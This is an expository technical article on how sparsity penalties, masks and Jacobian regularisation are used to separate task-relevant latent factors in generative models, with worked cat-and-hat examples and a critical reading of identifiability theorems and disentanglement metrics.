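# Sparsity penalties for separating task-relevant latent factors in generative models, and the evidence on entanglement

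## Latent factors, entanglement and sparsity: the background

A sparsity penalty is a term in a model's training objective that discourages using many numbers where a few would do. Researchers apply such penalties to generative models, which produce images, text and other data. The aim is to find which of a model's hidden numbers matter for a given task, such as adding a hat to a picture of a cat, and to keep the task from using the others. If this works, a user can add the hat without changing the cat's coat, and a researcher can identify the numbers that represent "hat" and expect them to represent nothing else. Researchers disagree about how well it works. Some of the disagreement is about mathematics and some is about experiments, but much of it arises because researchers use the word "entangled" for two different failures.

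### Generative models and their latent codes

A generative model makes data in two steps. It draws a list of numbers, called the latent code, at random from a simple distribution, called the prior. It then turns the list into an image, a sentence or another kind of data. Each number in the code is a latent coordinate. The properties that vary in the data, such as pose, lighting or colour, are called factors. A coordinate does not have to match a factor.

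Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks that train together. The encoder takes a picture x and returns a range of plausible codes z for it, in the form of a mean and a spread for each coordinate. The decoder takes a code and returns a picture. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

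The first term is high when the decoder can reproduce the picture from a code produced by the encoder. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution over codes, q(z|x), moves away from the prior p(z). The prior is usually a Gaussian with independent coordinates of equal spread, so it looks the same from every direction.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder in its basic form. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) describes two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise, which serves as the latent code, into samples, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those samples from real data. In StyleGAN, the image generator presented in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), the latent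 code has 512 numbers, and an extra network first converts it into an intermediate code of the same length. The conversion helps because random codes have to produce each combination of factors about as often as it appears in the training pictures. If the pictures include no long-haired men, the generator must distort the mapping from codes to pictures so that no random code produces one, and moving in a straight line through the code then changes hair length and masculinity together. The intermediate code does not have to follow a fixed distribution, so training can partly undo this distortion.

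### The rotation problem

Suppose pictures of cats differ only in how much hat the cat is wearing (h) and how dark its coat is (c), with the average cat at zero on both. If the task is "wearing a hat", the ideal latent code is (h, c). *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also includes an experiment with cat pictures and hats.

Suppose training arrives at (h+c, h−c) instead. This code loses no information, because half the sum of its coordinates is h and half their difference is c. A decoder that first computes h and c this way draws exactly the same pictures. For example, a cat with h = 1 and c = 0.5 has the code (1.5, 0.5), from which the decoder recovers 1 and 0.5. But neither coordinate represents the hat or the coat alone. Raising the first by 1 while keeping the second fixed adds half a unit of hat and darkens the coat by half a unit.

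The prior does not distinguish the clean code (h, c) from the rotated code (h+c, h−c). If h and c are independent Gaussians of equal spread, then h+c and h−c are too, with a spread √2 times larger. After rescaling, the two models give every picture the same probability. Labels alone do not distinguish the codes either. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a linear predictor fitted by maximum likelihood makes identical predictions from a code and from any invertible linear transformation of it. For the hat, the predictor puts weights (1, 0) on the clean code and (½, ½) on the rotated one, and the predictions agree for every cat.

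In practice, VAEs do somewhat better than this argument suggests. Rhodes and Lee (2021), in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization*, explain that the usual encoder, which has a separate spread for each coordinate and no correlations between them, tends to align the coordinates with the directions in which the picture changes fastest, then next fastest, and so on. This determines an orientation only where the rates of change differ, so if hat and coat alter the picture equally strongly, the coordinates can still mix them.

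The best-known general statement of the problem is in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018; presented at a 2019 conference). It proves that, for any prior with two or more independent coordinates, infinitely many invertible transformations of the code make every new coordinate depend on every old one while leaving the distribution of codes, and therefore of the data, unchanged. A method that uses only the data cannot distinguish the original code from a transformed one, so whatever it learns is entangled with respect to at least one of them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that unlimited data would not change this. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 VAEs, covering six methods and seven data sets, and found that the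 random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. Without labels, there seemed to be no way to pick out the good runs.

The theorem shows that something besides the raw data is needed to choose among models that fit the data equally well. Separation may still be possible in practice, since the theorem covers arbitrary generative models, and Locatello and colleagues noted that real data may have structure a method can exploit. Researchers have since treated the theorem as a starting point. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists what later guarantees rely on: data from interventions, pairs of samples that differ in a few factors, several environments, change over time, or limits on what the decoder can compute. Sparsity is another possible way to choose among the models.

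### Reading a factor and changing it

Calling a code entangled may mean that the hat can't be read from its own coordinate, or that changing the hat through that coordinate also changes the coat. The rotated code has both problems, so it is easy to mistake them for one.

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, gave the two properties separate names. A coordinate is consistent with a factor if holding the coordinate fixed keeps the factor fixed, even when the rest of the code changes. It is restricted to the factor if changing the coordinate changes only that factor. Shu and colleagues show that neither property implies the other, and two small variants of the cat code illustrate why.

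In the code (h, c+h), the first coordinate represents only the hat, so the hat can be read from it exactly. But the decoder recovers the coat by subtracting the first coordinate from the second, so raising the first coordinate alone adds a hat and also makes the coat paler. In the code (h+c, c), changing the first coordinate alone changes only the hat, but the hat can't be read from that coordinate alone, because it has the same value for a pale cat in a hat and a dark cat without one.

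Shu and colleagues prove that every coordinate of a code is consistent with its own factor if and only if every coordinate is restricted to its own factor. This result is of little help to a method that looks only for the factors of one task, because consistency for a single factor doesn't guarantee restriction, or the reverse.

### Sparsity, the Jacobian and identifiability

Two common penalties encourage a task to use few numbers. The L0 penalty counts the nonzero entries of a vector, and the L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. For the vector (0.9, 0, −0.3), L0 is 2 and L1 is 1.2. L0 more directly measures how few numbers are used, but it changes in whole-number jumps, so it has no slope for gradient-based training to follow. L1 does have a slope, so it is usually used instead of L0.

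The entries differ from paper to paper. Rhodes and Lee note that "sparse VAE" may refer to codes with small or zero values, to networks with few nonzero weights, or, in their own work, to a sparse Jacobian. The Jacobian of a function is a table of the rates at which each output changes with each input, with one row per output and one column per input. Rhodes and Lee penalise the Jacobian of the generator, so that each latent coordinate affects few pixels. Zheng and colleagues use the Jacobian of the task, whose nonzero entries show which latent coordinates the task depends on.

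For the hat task, the clean code (h, c) gives the row (1, 0) and the rotated code gives (½, ½). L0 is 1 for the clean row and 2 for the rotated row, but L1 is 1 for both, because the rotated code's larger coordinates allow smaller entries. Dividing its coordinates by √2 gives them the same spread as h and c, and its row becomes (0.71, 0.71), with an L1 of 1.41. An L1 penalty can therefore favor the clean axes, but only if something such as the prior holds the scale fixed. A sum of squares cannot favor them even then, because it is 1 for both rows at equal scale.

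A sparse readout computes the task's value from few coordinates, while a sparse edit changes the attribute by changing few coordinates. If h stands for the hat and c for the coat, the coordinates (h, c+h) give the hat a sparse readout, but adding a hat while keeping the coat requires raising both. With (h+c, c), adding the hat changes only the first coordinate, but reading whether it is present requires both. A sparsity penalty on the readout therefore does not automatically make edits sparse, or vice versa.

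A penalty that prefers the right code in one example does not guarantee that a model will recover the true factors in general. Theorists therefore look for identifiability, which means that every model that fits the data perfectly under the stated assumptions recovers the true factors, up to stated ambiguities. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) defines these ambiguities using the map from the true factors to the code, which combines generating the data and encoding it. The factors are identified up to a class of maps if this map belongs to the class. The strictest class in common use allows only reordering and rescaling. A looser one lets each coordinate be any smooth invertible function of a single factor, and the affine class allows any invertible linear mixture plus a shift. The rotated cat code recovers the factors up to an affine map but fails the stricter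 standards, so a claim of identifiability needs to specify the class. Zheng and colleagues instead aim to separate the task's factors as a group from all others, and allow mixing inside the group.

### How researchers measure separation

Testing such claims requires data whose true factors are known, which usually means synthetic data. The coefficient of determination, R², is the share of a factor's variance that a regression on the code explains. Its maximum is 1, and rotating the code doesn't change it, since the regression can undo the mixing. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) therefore treats it as a measure of predictability rather than of identifiability. R² is more informative when computed for both relevant and irrelevant factors. Zheng and colleagues want the coordinates assigned to a task to have a high R² with the relevant factors and a low R² with the irrelevant ones.

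The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with one coordinate, choosing the pairing that gives the best total, and averages the absolute correlations. Mueller and colleagues use a looser version in which two factors may share a coordinate. When nobody knows the true factors, researchers can compute the score between two training runs with different random starts, a use that *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes. It then tests whether the model finds the same coordinates again. (In the paper by Zheng and colleagues, "MCC" stands for the Matthews correlation coefficient, an unrelated measure of classification.)

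Disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) are computed from a table of importances. To build it, a researcher trains a model to predict the factors from the code and records how much each coordinate contributes to predicting each factor. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) defines D for one coordinate as 1 minus the entropy of its importances across the K factors, with logarithms to base K. D is 1 if the coordinate matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. C does the same for one factor across the coordinates, so it falls when several coordinates contribute to that factor. The overall D is an average over coordinates, weighted by importance, and the overall C is a plain average over factors. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) used this family of scores to compare the latent spaces of a GAN trained on real images.

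The scores below are for independent h and c with equal spread, and a predictor that divides its weight evenly between duplicate coordinates.

| Code | R² | MCC | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (h, c) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (h+c, h−c) | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| (h, h, c) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |

Each score misleads under some conditions, many of which Joshi and colleagues identified using hand-built codes. The most relevant here is correlation between factors. They prove that MCC approaches 1 for linearly mixed codes as this correlation grows, although the mixing stays the same. The code (2h+c, h+2c), for example, scores 0.89 when hat and coat are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. MCC was also 1 for codes that had dropped most of the factors, as long as the remaining coordinates were clean, and 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many coordinates as samples. D has the opposite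 tendency on correlated factors and can fall close to zero for mild mixing. R² was the most reliable, but it cannot detect rotation at all.

All of these scores concern reading factors from the code. None of them tests how the output changes when a coordinate is edited, so that requires a separate measure. Mueller and colleagues define selectivity as the size of an edit's effect on its target factor divided by the summed size of its effects on all other factors. The hat h can be read without error from the code (h, c+h), but an edit to the first coordinate has a selectivity of only 1 because it changes the coat c by as much as the hat.

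## How an L1 mask or sparse operator assigns latent factors to a task

To add a hat by changing the latent code, a method has to choose which coordinates to change and by how much. The most direct construction makes these choices with two learned vectors. The shift d lists an amount to add to each coordinate of the code s. The mask m has one entry between 0 and 1 per coordinate, which scales that amount. The generator then draws a picture from the edited code

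s′ = s + m ⊙ d,

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A coordinate whose mask entry is zero keeps its old value. Each task has its own mask and shift, and these stay the same for every picture, whereas a sparse autoencoder penalises the activations of each input separately. Zheng and colleagues use a task operator of this kind in their cat experiment: an L1-penalised mask limits which coordinates the operator changes, and a GAN generator turns the result into a picture.

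Training minimises

L(m, d) = T(m, d) + λ Σⱼ |mⱼ|.

The task loss T is low when the edited pictures show the attribute. It can come from a hat classifier or from a discriminator that compares edited pictures with real pictures of cats in hats. λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes using a coordinate. A hat classifier does not measure whether the cat's coat has changed, so with that task loss, only the penalty discourages changing the coat.

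### Which coordinates stay in the mask

Consider one coordinate j and hold everything else fixed. Raising mⱼ from zero adds λmⱼ to the penalty, so the coordinate survives only if it lowers the task loss by more than that:

T(0) − T(mⱼ) > λmⱼ.

For a small mⱼ, the left side is about gⱼmⱼ, where gⱼ = −dⱼ ∂T/∂s′ⱼ is the rate at which the task loss falls as the entry leaves zero. The entry therefore leaves zero if gⱼ is greater than λ. If the task loss is convex in mⱼ, meaning that increases in mⱼ have diminishing returns, an entry with a smaller gⱼ stays at exactly zero. An entry that leaves zero grows until the rate at which it reduces the task loss has dropped to λ or it reaches its upper limit of 1.

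Suppose a hat classifier responds mainly to hats but also slightly to dark coats, with a score of h + 0.2c. The task is to raise the score by 1, the shift is fixed at (1, 1), and the task loss is (1 − m_h − 0.2m_c)². Without a penalty, the mask (1, 0) has a loss of zero, but so does (0.8, 1), which also darkens the coat by a full unit. Training can end at either. With an L1 penalty of weight λ = 0.1, the first mask has a total loss of 0.10 and the second 0.18. The lowest total loss, 0.0975, is at (0.95, 0). The score is then 0.05 short of its target, but the coat entry stays at zero because raising it would reduce the task loss at a rate of only 0.02 while increasing the penalty at a rate of 0.1.

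The mask drops the coat here only because the hat coordinate is available. When both entries are zero, the coat entry lowers the task loss at a rate of 0.4, four times the penalty rate, so a mask without access to the hat coordinate would darken the coat instead. The rule also doesn't use the meaning of each coordinate, so if the classifier responded more strongly to the coat than to the hat, the same penalty would keep the coat and drop the hat.

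A squared penalty doesn't produce exact zeros because its slope at zero is zero, so even a small improvement from using a coordinate outweighs the penalty near zero. With 0.1(m_h² + m_c²) in place of the L1 term, the best mask is about (0.88, 0.18), which darkens the coat a little for every cat. However, L1 also shrinks the entries it keeps, which is why the hat entry stops at 0.95. Training again without the penalty, using only the surviving coordinates, can remove this shrinkage.

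### The scaling loophole

The example held the shift d fixed. If training can change d too, it can make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing any picture. Halving m and doubling d, for instance, halves the penalty but leaves the product m ⊙ d, and therefore the picture, unchanged. Dividing m by 100 and multiplying d by 100 reduces the penalty on the clean edit from 0.10 to 0.001 and on the coat-changing edit from 0.18 to 0.0018. The clean edit still has the smaller penalty, but the difference falls from 0.08 to 0.0008, which is too small to have much influence on training.

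Ordinary gradient descent moves in this direction. The penalty pushes m down at every step, and the task loss restores the edit by raising both m and d, so m gradually shrinks and d grows. This drift is slow. With very small steps, d eventually grows as the cube root of training time, so halving the penalty requires about eight times as much training. A short run may therefore give a sparse mask even though minimizing the objective does not require one.

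Restricting the mask entries to the range from 0 to 1 does not close the loophole, because half of an allowed value is also allowed. Limiting the shift does. If no entry of d can exceed D in absolute value, the cheapest way to make a change aⱼ = mⱼdⱼ is to use the largest allowed shift and set mⱼ to |aⱼ|/D. The penalty then becomes λ/D times the L1 norm of the edit itself. A penalty of (μ/2)dⱼ² on the shift also works. With the best split between mask and shift, each change costs

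(3/2) λ^(2/3) μ^(1/3) |aⱼ|^(2/3).

This rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so it concentrates the edit in fewer coordinates than L1 does.

A simpler remedy is to drop the separate mask and penalise the edit directly. *Expanding the Latent Space of StyleGAN for Real Face Editing* (2022) applies an L1 penalty to the editing direction for each facial attribute, guided by a pretrained attribute classifier. Like an L1 penalty on the readout, this penalty works only if the scale of the code is fixed, which a frozen generator guarantees.

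### Counting coordinates instead of adding up sizes

An L0 penalty adds a fixed amount for each nonzero entry, whatever its size. In the hat example, with a penalty of 0.1 per nonzero entry, the best mask is (1, 0), with no shrinkage. Scaling entries down also no longer reduces the penalty, because dividing a nonzero entry by 100 does not make it zero. But the best mask is hard to find, because 512 coordinates have 2⁵¹² possible subsets and the number of nonzero entries gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

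The usual solution is to make the mask random during training. Each coordinate has a gate that is open (1) with probability pⱼ and closed (0) otherwise. The penalty is the expected number of open gates, Σⱼ pⱼ, which changes smoothly with the probabilities. Halving a probability and doubling the shift no longer gives the same edit. If the target is one unit of hat, then with p = 0.5 and d = 2, half the edits add two units and the other half add none. The squared error is 1 in both cases, compared with 0 for p = 1 and d = 1.

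Bereket and Karaletsos (2023), in *Modelling Cellular Perturbations with the Sparse Additive Mechanism Shift Variational Autoencoder*, used gates of this kind to model experiments in which biologists alter the activity of a chosen gene in each cell and then measure the activity of thousands of genes. Each alteration, or perturbation, plays the role of a task. Their model, SAMS-VAE, describes a treated cell by a code for its ordinary state plus a shift e ⊙ m for each perturbation it received, where the gates m are all zeros or ones. All cells with the same perturbation share the same e and m. During training, the model samples gates that are fully open or closed but computes gradients from a smoothed version of them.

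The sparsity comes from a prior under which each gate is open with a small probability α. Opening a gate with certainty, rather than closing it, adds a penalty of log((1−α)/α) to the variational objective. This is 6.9 for α = 0.001, the value in their main experiment. Using a coordinate therefore improves the objective if it raises the total log-likelihood of the cells with that perturbation by more than 6.9 plus the penalty for specifying the shift. For 150 cells, 6.9 is an average gain of about 0.05 per cell. The shift has a Gaussian prior, which also penalizes very large values.

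Bereket and Karaletsos tested the model on 118,461 cells with 722 perturbations, using 100 latent coordinates, and compared it with the same model trained with every gate fixed open. When both models had an encoder that used the estimated perturbation effect, the gates improved the test log-likelihood from −1756.57 to −1756.40, a gain about as large as the variation between training runs. The correlation between predicted and measured average effects improved more, from 0.57 to 0.72, and reached 0.77 when the shift could also depend on the mask. But with the simplest encoder, the gates reduced this correlation from 0.52 to 0.30. A conditional VAE with no gates also reached 0.77, although it had the worst likelihood of all the models. Each correlation comes from a single run, the best for its model, so small differences are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

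A classifier given only a perturbation's mask predicted the altered gene's biological pathway with 89% accuracy, compared with 78% for masks from SVAE+, an earlier sparse model. Genes in the same pathway therefore tend to use similar sets of coordinates, but the test does not show that any one coordinate represents a single biological factor. In a second data set, where some cells had received two perturbations, the models with and without gates predicted the effects of unseen combinations about equally well. Their success seems to come from adding the shifts, which both models do.

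In a latent space whose coordinates do not match the factors, the edit that changes the fewest coordinates may not be the one that leaves the rest of the image unchanged. *Identity-preserving Editing of Multiple Facial Attributes by Learning Global Edit Directions* (2023) reports that, in StyleGAN2's latent space, the edits that best preserved a person's identity changed about 150 of 512 coordinates slightly, rather than a few strongly. An L1 penalty can allow for such edits. Changing 150 coordinates by 0.1 each and changing 5 by 3 each both have an L1 norm of 15, but their L0 counts are 150 and 5.

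### Masks inside image generators

A mask can also separate what changes between groups of pictures from what stays the same. *Multi-Domain Image Generation and Translation with Identifiability Guarantees* (Xie et al., 2023) considers several domains, such as faces with and without glasses, with no pairs showing the same person in both. Xie et al. point out that infinitely many ways of pairing the pictures are consistent with the same separate collections. For example, a model could match each cat without a hat to the same cat in a hat, or to a cat of another colour in a hat, and still produce the right collection of pictures in each domain. The paper's method, i-StyleGAN, chooses among the pairings by keeping the change between domains small.

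Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning*, write the i-StyleGAN mask as

z = ε + M ⊙ F_u(ε),

where ε is random noise, u is the domain, and F_u is a learned function that produces the shift for that domain. The shift can therefore depend on the noise instead of being a fixed vector. The L1 penalty applies to M, which all domains share. A zero entry marks a coordinate that no domain changes, and a nonzero entry marks one that may vary with the domain. With only two domains this works much like a task mask. With hats, glasses and ties as separate domains, M would show which coordinates any of them uses, but not which coordinates belong to hats. The loss that Li and colleagues write down has no term for the size of F_u(ε), so the scaling loophole remains open unless the network itself limits that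 size.

When Li and colleagues trained i-StyleGAN on celebrity photographs with and without glasses as two domains, adding glasses sometimes changed the person's apparent gender. Their version adds a second sparsity penalty, described below, and they report more stable samples. They also trained this version without the restriction on the mask and compared the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the features of generated pictures are from those of real ones (lower is better). The restriction made little difference on the faces (2.57 with it, 2.60 without) but a large one on red and green handwritten digits (8.74 with it, 31.74 without). Because FID measures whether each domain looks right as a collection, the difference on digits shows that the restriction helped generation but doesn't show that it separated colour from shape.

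Sparse Attribute Transfer goes further and lets each task change only one latent feature. Amodio, Assouel and colleagues (2020), in *Image-to-image Mapping with Many Domains by Sparse Attribute Transfer*, trained an encoder and a decoder to reproduce pictures, and placed an edit between them. For each attribute, a softmax function produces positive weights a that add up to 1, and the edit changes the features v to

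a ⊙ (s₂v² + s₁v + b) + (1 − a) ⊙ v,

with s₂, s₁ and b learned for that attribute. An L1 penalty on these weights would have no effect, because their L1 norm is always 1. Amodio and colleagues use an entropy penalty instead, which is zero only when one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. They tried a linear edit first, but it wasn't flexible enough.

On celebrity faces, their average FID was 37.6, compared with 51.7 for the best version of StarGAN, a translation model that must be able to turn each edited picture back into the original. Without the entropy penalty, the score was 41.4, still well below StarGAN's, so most of the advantage must come from other parts of the design. The 3.8-point difference is also small beside the variation between attributes, which had a standard deviation of about 15. The design also makes the edits hard to interpret. A single feature has a value at every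 location in the picture, and a second network determines where the edit applies and copies the original pixels everywhere else. If the background stays the same after the model adds glasses, that may be because of the copying rather than a clean latent feature.

A sparsity penalty can also apply to an operator more general than a mask. One version of *S3Editor* (2024), a framework for editing faces in video, transforms the latent code with a matrix and applies a group penalty to the matrix's rows, which tends to set entire rows to zero. If the matrix computes the change to the code, a row of zeros leaves the corresponding coordinate unchanged, as a zero in the mask does. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) applies its sparsity penalty to the style codes instead.

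### Penalising the effect on the picture

None of these penalties controls what a selected coordinate does to the picture. Rhodes and Lee penalise that effect directly, with no task or labels. Their model adds the L1 norm of the generator's Jacobian to the VAE objective, with weight γ:

E[log p(x|z) − γ‖J_g(z)‖₁] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The method estimates the Jacobian by slightly changing each latent coordinate in turn, generating the picture again, and recording the change in every pixel. With ten coordinates, training took about two and a half hours instead of 45 minutes.

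The effect of the penalty depends on whether the factors alter different pixels. Suppose one unit of hat changes 100 pixels by 1 each, and one unit of coat darkness changes 900 other pixels by 1 each. The clean code has a Jacobian norm of 1,000. In the rotated code, scaled to the same spread, each coordinate changes all 1,000 pixels by about 0.71, for a total norm of about 1,414, so the penalty selects the clean code. But if the two factors change the same 500 pixels by equal amounts in the same direction, the clean code has a norm of 1,000 and the rotated code only about 707, because one of its coordinates has no effect. The penalty then selects the rotated code. Rhodes and Lee expect little benefit for changes that affect the whole picture, such as lighting, or for factors that alter the same object in the same place.

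They tested the favorable case with pictures of three identical dots in varying positions. Every dot changes the picture equally strongly, so nothing pushes a standard VAE to give each dot its own coordinates. With the L1 term, individual coordinates moved individual dots. Separation was significantly better than in the standard model on pictures whose factors lay close together, but not significantly different across the whole data set. A coordinate that moves the first dot in some pictures may move another dot in others. This is a problem for a task mask, which selects the same coordinates for every picture and so relies on each one controlling the same factor throughout the data.

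Later methods apply the Jacobian penalty to only part of the code. *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees* (2024) divides the code into content and style and penalises only the columns for style. Li and colleagues do the same for the coordinates that the i-StyleGAN mask lets vary between domains. Their combined objective limits both how many coordinates vary between domains and how much of the picture each affects.

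### Thresholds instead of penalties

A researcher can make a mask without gradient descent by scoring how important each coordinate of a trained model is for the task and setting every coordinate below a cutoff to zero. Even an L1-trained mask often needs a cutoff, since ordinary gradient steps tend to jump back and forth around zero without landing on it.

In *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate such a mask for a privacy application, where a transformed picture should remain useful to one chosen classifier but not to others. An encoder produces 512 coordinates, and a decoder turns them into a new picture for the chosen classifier, which stays frozen. Each coordinate's score averages how far its distribution is from the prior and how strongly the classifier's loss responds to it, with both quantities rescaled to run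 from 0 to 1. The mask keeps coordinates that score at least a fixed fraction of the highest score. The method first calculates the mask after a warm-up period, then recalculates it every five epochs while the encoder and decoder continue to train. They can therefore adapt to losing the discarded coordinates, which a single cutoff at the end would not allow.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the chosen classifier reached 67.4% accuracy without a mask and 70.1% with one. Part of this gain may come from longer training, since the masked model trained for 45 epochs and the unmasked one for 30. Other classifiers fell to about 1%, the level of random guessing, with or without the mask, so this drop came mainly from the rest of the method.

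An experiment on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, is closer to separating factors. Guo and colleagues transformed the pictures so that living things could still be distinguished from non-living things with 96.8% accuracy, while a ten-category classifier's accuracy fell to 17.6%. Six of the categories are animals and four are vehicles, so someone who knew only whether a picture showed a living thing could guess its category 20% of the time. The classifier's result is therefore what one would expect if it could recover only that distinction. But nobody retrained the classifier on the transformed pictures, and a retrained one might recover more information.

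### What training can rearrange

These methods also differ in what can change during training.

| Method | What limits the coordinates used | Learned together | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-StyleGAN, Xie et al. | L1 norm of a mask shared by all domains | Mask, domain shifts, generator, discriminator | Nothing |
| Sparse Attribute Transfer, Amodio and colleagues | Entropy of the weights that select a feature | Encoder, decoder, weights, edits, discriminator | Nothing |
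| Jacobian L1, Rhodes and Lee | L1 norm of the generator's Jacobian | Encoder, generator | Nothing |
| SAMS-VAE, Bereket and Karaletsos | Prior that makes open gates costly | Encoder, decoder, gates, shifts | Nothing |
| Variational Feature Compression, Guo and colleagues | Cutoff on importance scores | Encoder, decoder | Target classifier; mask between updates |

A mask can only select from the coordinates a model has. Suppose a frozen generator uses the rotated code (h+c, h−c), and the hat classifier again gives a score of h + 0.2c. This score equals 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.4 times the second. Adding a full hat without changing the coat requires raising both coordinates by 1, with an L1 norm of 2. Raising only the first by 1.67 gives the same score with a norm of 1.67, but it adds 0.83 units of hat and darkens the coat by the same amount. L1 and L0 both select this second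 edit, even though its selectivity is only 1.

If the generator trains together with the mask, it can change the code itself. With the spread of the coordinates held fixed, the sparse edit to the rotated code has a norm of 1.18, while adding a hat in the clean code has a norm of only 1, so the penalty now favors giving the hat its own coordinate. An edit along a coordinate aligned exactly with the classifier's score has a slightly smaller norm, 0.98, and reaches the target by adding 0.96 units of hat and darkening the coat by 0.19. Joint training can undo most of the mixing in the code, but it also builds the classifier's slight response to dark coats into the new hat coordinate.

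## A first view: a sparsity penalty is enough to isolate what a task needs

In the cat example, training the generator with an L1 penalty gave the hat a coordinate almost free of the coat. The most optimistic view of sparsity penalties is that this happens in general. If a model fits the data perfectly and its tasks depend on as few coordinates as possible, then the coordinates a task depends on contain what the task needs and nothing else. Zheng and colleagues make the strongest case for this view in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, with a theorem, a test on synthetic data and several sets of pictures. In a lay summary, they write that AI systems can discover such representations "even without human supervision or carefully designed assumptions". But the theorem does need assumptions, and one is more restrictive than it looks.

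### What the theorem guarantees

Zheng and colleagues describe each observation as o = f(s), where s is the vector of true factors and f is an unknown smooth function that loses no information. The value of a task is g = u(s), apart from noise that their notation omits. In the full model, s changes over time and leads to actions, which contribute to tasks. The first half of the paper is about identifying which tasks are active at each moment. Consecutive moments need not be connected, so the results about factors also apply to unrelated pictures.

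Suppose a trained model produces the same observations o = f̂(ŝ) and the same task values g = û(ŝ) from a different code ŝ, such as a rotated version of s. Since f and f̂ both preserve all information, there is an invertible map φ with ŝ = φ(s). Locatello and colleagues showed that, without further conditions, φ can mix every factor into every coordinate of ŝ.

The Jacobian J_u has one row per task and one column per factor. The entries of row k that are nonzero for at least some observations mark the factors relevant to task k, a set called I_k. The function u, not the task's name, determines what counts as relevant, so if the hat labels respond slightly to dark coats, the coat is a relevant factor. In the same way, row k of J_û marks the learned coordinates on which the task's value depends. Proposition 2 compares the number of nonzero entries in the two rows when there is no penalty:

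‖(J_û)ₖ‖₀ ≥ ‖(J_u)ₖ‖₀.

Zheng and colleagues call a model trained without regard to particular tasks a generalist. Such a model spreads each task over at least as many coordinates as the task has relevant factors, and possibly many more. Theorem 2 adds a limit on the total count, ‖J_û‖₀ ≤ ‖J_u‖₀, and concludes that

ŝ_π(Iₖ) = ψₖ(s_Iₖ),

where ψₖ is an invertible function and π only relabels the coordinates. The learned coordinates for a task then depend on the relevant factors alone and contain all the information about them. Nobody has to know the true count in advance. The true code is one of the codes that fit the data, so the sparsest code that fits cannot have a higher count.

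A task can have more than one relevant factor. Suppose a cat's hat varies in height a and width b, both positive, and its coat varies in darkness c. If the task value is the hat's area, ab, then the task's row is (b, a, 0), with a count of 2.

| Learned code | Formula for the area | Count | Coordinates the task uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b, c) | ŝ₁ŝ₂ | 2 | Height and width |
| (a+b, a−b, c) | (ŝ₁² − ŝ₂²)/4 | 2 | Two mixtures of height and width |
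| (a, b+c, c) | ŝ₁(ŝ₂ − ŝ₃) | 3 | Height, width and coat |
| (ab, b, c) | ŝ₁ | 1 | Area only |

The limit on the count rules out (a, b+c, c), which mixes the coat into the width. It allows (a+b, a−b, c), because ψₖ may be any invertible function of height and width. It also allows (ab, b, c), even though that code leaves the hat's width outside the task's coordinates, and only the theorem's assumptions exclude it.

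### How the proof works

The proof starts from the chain rule. For any learned coordinate ŝₘ,

∂û/∂ŝₘ = Σⱼ (∂u/∂sⱼ)(∂sⱼ/∂ŝₘ).

Suppose the learned task does not depend on ŝₘ, so that the left side is always zero. For the hat's area, this gives

b (∂a/∂ŝₘ) + a (∂b/∂ŝₘ) = 0.

For a single cat, the two terms could cancel. Suppose for now that the derivatives ∂a/∂ŝₘ and ∂b/∂ŝₘ have the same values, p and q, for every cat. A cat with a = 1 and b = 1 gives p + q = 0, and a cat with a = 2 and b = 1 gives p + 2q = 0. The only solution is p = q = 0, so neither the height nor the width depends on ŝₘ. A task with n relevant factors needs n such equations. The relevant factors therefore depend only on coordinates that the learned task uses.

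Because φ is invertible, each factor can be paired with a different coordinate on which it depends; if no such pairing existed, the determinant of the Jacobian of φ⁻¹ would be zero. The task must use every coordinate paired with one of the n relevant factors, so it uses at least n coordinates, which is Proposition 2. The argument also shows that the coordinates a generalist uses for a task already determine every relevant factor. So under Zheng and colleagues' own assumptions, a generalist can err only by including too much, although they warn that it may also miss some task-relevant variables.

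If every task uses at least as many coordinates as it has relevant factors, and the sparsity limit keeps the total no higher than the true total, then no task can use extra coordinates. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) uses the same counting step in a proof about individual concepts. In the hat example, height and width therefore depend on exactly two learned coordinates. Since φ is invertible, those two coordinates are also a function of height and width alone.

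The published proof goes beyond the stated theorem and concludes that the irrelevant factors do not depend on the task's learned coordinates either. If that were true, changing those coordinates would not change the coat, which is what image editing requires. This step relies on the relevant and irrelevant factors being independent, although Zheng and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that they do not assume independence. Even if the true factors were independent, the conclusion would not follow; the code (h, c+h) is a counterexample. Theorem 2 does not need this step.

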